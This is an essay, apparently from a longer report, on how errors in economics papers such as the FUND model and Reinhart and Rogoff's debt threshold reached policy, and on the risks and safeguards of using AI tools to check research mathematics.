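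Ackerman and Munitz wrote in Grist that the next version of FUND would fix the fault, but that the government had used the faulty version. They also discuss the fault in *Climate Damages in the FUND Model* (2017). In his reply to a later article of theirs, *Debating climate economics* (2016), Tol dismisses their concerns as old and accuses them of repeating their own mistakes, but ends with some improvements to FUND that they had prompted.

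Although the algebra is not in doubt, its effect on the official value of $21 is uncertain. That value weights three models equally, so an error of $1 in FUND moves it by 33 cents. Even if correcting the equation had doubled FUND's estimate to $12, the official value would have been $23. Leaving FUND out would have raised it to $28.50. Ackerman and Munitz also objected to FUND's assumption about how carbon dioxide fertilises crops, arguing that it relied on outdated research. Their critique appeared about a year after the official value. The faulty equation was part of official policy for about three years, until the government adopted newer versions of all three models in 2013.

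### The debt threshold

In "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year, while economies with less debt had grown by 3% or more. Paul Ryan, chair of the US House Budget Committee, cited the paper in his 2013 budget plan. Olli Rehn, the EU's economic affairs commissioner, used the 90% threshold to defend spending cuts.

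Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and failed. He then asked the authors for their spreadsheet. In April 2013, three years after the paper came out, he and his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected average of +2.2%. Their figures for the ten countries that had exceeded the threshold since 1946 are enough to rework the calculation:

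| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth | Used in the published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | No |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | No |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | No |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | Yes |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | Yes |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | Yes |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | One year only, −7.6% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | Yes |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | Yes |

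Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country the same weight regardless of how many years it had spent above the threshold, so New Zealand's single year counted as much as Britain's nineteen. A typing error had also changed New Zealand's figure from −7.6% to −7.9%. The seven countries' figures average −0.07%, which rounds to the published −0.1%.

The best-known mistake is a spreadsheet formula that stopped five rows too early and left out the first five countries in the alphabet. It explains little of the difference between the averages of −0.1% and 2.2%. Australia's and Canada's high-debt years were missing from the data anyway, so extending the formula adds only Belgium and raises the average to 0.3%. Restoring the missing years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand and correcting the typing error raises it to 1.9%. Weighting every year equally then gives 2.2%.

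The effect attributed to each error depends on the order of the corrections. Changing the weights first raises the average from −0.1% to 1.7% by itself, because New Zealand's bad year becomes one of 71 observations instead of one of seven. An auditor who reports what each error contributed should therefore state the order.

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. Their defense had some merit, because nineteen consecutive years in one country are not nineteen independent pieces of evidence. Growth was also still lower at high debt in the corrected figures, falling from 4.2% in the least indebted group to 2.2% in the most indebted. But the sudden drop at 90% that politicians had quoted disappeared. Nobody can say how much budget policy would have differed if that drop had never been reported, because many governments had other reasons to cut spending.

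### How long corrected results last

A correction does not reach everyone who relies on the original. In Tol's paper "The Economic Effects of Climate Change" (2009), two estimates of the effect of warming were missing their minus signs. Tol published a correction five years later, blaming "gremlins" for the error (quoted in Gelman, 2014, *The gremlins did it?*). By then the paper had 328 citations, according to the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, and a journalist had used it to argue that climate change would do more good than harm until about 2080. After the correction, all but one of the studies in the paper showed a negative or near-zero effect. Retraction Watch quotes a report that the correction put pressure on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to amend a section of its new report.

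In 2021, Hsiao and Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023) found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted papers, which is similar to some estimates for research in general. Some of those documents predate the retraction, so the 2.3% does not mean that the writers ignored a warning.

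Journals retract papers for fraud, plagiarism and honest mistakes, but seldom for a wrong formula. Evidence closer to the housing case comes from economics, where Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer followed the critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers rarely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers at the same rate, even when the problem raised in the comment was substantive.

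Citing a paper after it has been corrected is not always a mistake. Economists still cite Tirole's 1985 paper on bubbles for results that the recent correction leaves intact. To decide whether an error has persisted, someone has to read the citing passage and see which result it uses. This is quick to do for the White House chapter, because the citing sentence contains the number.

### From a clean report to a policy document

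If a checker misses such an error and reports no problems, the error could go uncorrected for longer. Referees might read the mathematics less carefully, readers might treat the paper as checked, and other researchers might then reuse its formula with less hesitation.

Experiments outside mathematics support the idea that referees would check less carefully. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them to events but was set to miss six of them. Students with the computer responded to 59% of those six events, and students without it to 97%. The students with the computer had been told that the instruments were always right but that the computer could be wrong. This is probably the most relevant result, because a silent alarm is much like a clean report, although watching dials is easier than following a proof.

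Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong automated result. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

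In another experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. About 84% of those working alone solved it, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and also trained to use it. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might solve the problem. But a better checker can also make people less watchful, because they see it fail less often.

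Automated checking can reduce published errors even if it makes referees less careful. Suppose a referee finds 30% of the errors in a paper, about the rate in the medical experiments, and a checker finds 75%. If their misses are independent, together they find 82.5%. If the referee sees a clean report and stops reading the mathematics, the total falls to the checker's 75%, which is still far more than the referee would have found alone.

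Relying on the checker is most dangerous for errors it is bad at finding. If a specialist would notice half of the implausible inputs in a cost estimate and the checker only a fifth, the two working independently would find 60%. If the specialist relies on the checker instead, they would find only 20%. Journals would therefore miss the most additional errors where referees know something that is not in the paper, such as what a road usually costs per kilometre.

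The word "checked" can also be true and still mislead. A model that read the debt paper in 2010 could have accurately reported that it found no mistake, because the spreadsheet rows are not in the paper. In the housing paper, a model might well have detected that the growth rates do not add up to 3.7%, but it would have needed the code to find the mistakes that Greaney found. A civil servant who reads "the authors verified the mathematics with AI" learns none of this. Even a clean report that covers every step leaves some risk of a mistake, about 10% in the 40-step example.

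Reuse makes the remaining errors harder to see. Suppose a ministry relies on 20 papers and each has an independent 10% chance of a serious error. There is an 88% chance that at least one is wrong, but the correct papers will usually outnumber the wrong ones. If all 20 use the same formula from one earlier paper, there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong. Their results will agree even if the formula is wrong, and a reviewer who counts papers will take the agreement as strong evidence.

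Every step in this sequence is plausible, and the experiments support the first one fairly well. The evidence for the others is an analogy with errors that spread without AI. A direct test would give referees papers with planted errors, show half of the referees a report falsely stating that the papers have no errors, and compare what the two groups find.

### Correct results under suspicion

A false flag instead casts doubt on correct work, and it too can spread faster than its correction. In 2016 a researcher used statcheck to examine more than 50,000 psychology articles and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The German Psychological Society objected that many of the flags were wrong and could harm the authors' reputations. The list of supposed errors in astrophysics had the same effect on a smaller scale.

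Errors reported by human experts carry a similar risk while they are still in dispute. Furth published his "autopsy" of the housing paper on November 13, 2023, calling its problems fatal. A week later he added Hsieh's objection and wrote that "perhaps I wrote an autopsy too early". The journal's decision to publish Greaney's comment suggests that Furth was largely right, but readers in November 2023 could not have known that. In the FUND dispute, the model's author, Tol, thought the critique itself was wrong. According to Ackerman in *The Tol controversy*, Tol asked the journal to retract or correct the critique, and the journal refused.

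The harm from false flags depends on what a government does with them. In the 40-step example, 55% of the papers without errors received at least one flag. A ministry that set aside every flagged paper would lose more than half of its sound evidence. It would be most likely to lose the papers with the longest derivations, because each extra step is another chance for a false flag.

Opponents of a rule could also use flags to delay it. Under the US Information Quality Act, people affected by information an agency publishes can ask the agency to correct it. A language model can produce a plausible request for a few cents, and the agency then has to pay somebody to examine it. The law also gives people who find real errors a way to get them fixed, so making requests much harder would be a mistake. Agencies could instead require each request to include the exact step, a recomputation and the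 name of a person who has checked it.

### Safeguards

In all three cases, critics found the mistakes because they had the working files. Greaney used the code that the journal had required Hsieh and Moretti to post, Herndon had the spreadsheet, and Ackerman and Munitz added switches to FUND's code that turned its parts on and off. This is good evidence for publishing files and indirect evidence for publishing audit logs, which would let a later reader see what a clean report covered. A useful log would include the version of the paper, the model and prompt, every flag with the reason for accepting or rejecting it, and the inputs that nobody traced to their source.

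Since 2019 the American Economic Association has had staff rerun authors' code before its journals publish a paper. This catches missing files and numbers in the paper that do not match the code's output, but it would not have caught the errors in the housing code, because rerunning faulty code gives the same wrong results.

A named person should also be accountable for the check. In a follow-up to the cockpit experiment, Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy, and those students made fewer errors of over-reliance. In another of their experiments, pairs missed about as much as individuals did. One accountable auditor may therefore be better than two who each assume that the other has read the derivation.

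The British government adopted a rule of this kind after an expensive mistake. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail contract because it had miscalculated the financial guarantees it required from bidders. Part of the error was failing to adjust for inflation, which is a missing unit conversion. A review of models across government then recommended that each important model have a named senior owner responsible for its quality, and the *Aqua Book*, the Treasury's 2015 guide to checking analysis, sets out who must do what. It is hard to tell how many errors this has prevented, since mistakes caught before publication seldom become public.

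Referees could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting a model's advice, including having them decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, though participants liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for a meal, so the size of the effect may be quite different for mathematics.

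The most direct safeguard is for a second person to recalculate the few numbers on which a decision depends, starting from the inputs. The White House chapter provides a good exercise. Its economists estimated that stricter regulation raises the logarithm of house prices by 0.1234, and they took 2.61 and 1.43 as the slopes of supply and demand. If both curves are straight lines in logarithms, the equivalent tax is

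exp(0.1234 × (2.61 + 1.43)/1.43) − 1 = 41.7%,

exactly as published. The predicted 9.0% increase in the number of homes is right too.

The recalculation also reveals two problems. According to the chapter, removing the tax would lower prices by 13.1%, but that is how much the tax raises them, so removing it would lower them by 11.6%. (The abstract of the housing paper contains the same error. If growth would be 36% higher without the restrictions, they lowered it by 26%.) The second problem matters more for policy. A footnote gives the standard error of the 0.1234 as 0.0538, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.018 and 0.229. The tax could then be anything from 5% to 91%, even if both slopes are exactly right. This calculation takes a few minutes with a calculator, and a reader learns more from it than from a report that the arithmetic is correct.

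Existing rules on AI deal more with disclosure and confidentiality than with accuracy. In January 2024 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, told reviewers to ask a journal's permission before using AI. This protects unpublished manuscripts, but a reviewer who has permission can use any model with any prompt. A May 2025 US executive order on "gold standard science" requires agencies to publish the data and models behind scientific information that influences important policies. This makes independent recalculation easier, but the order does not require anyone to do it.

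NICE, which appraises new treatments for England's health service, issued a position statement on AI in August 2024. It expects companies to declare where they used AI in preparing their evidence, justify the choice, and keep people involved. A company could meet these requirements with a checker that misses most errors, because the statement sets no minimum recall. NICE is still better protected by its independent academic reviewers, who have the company's model as well as the report about it.
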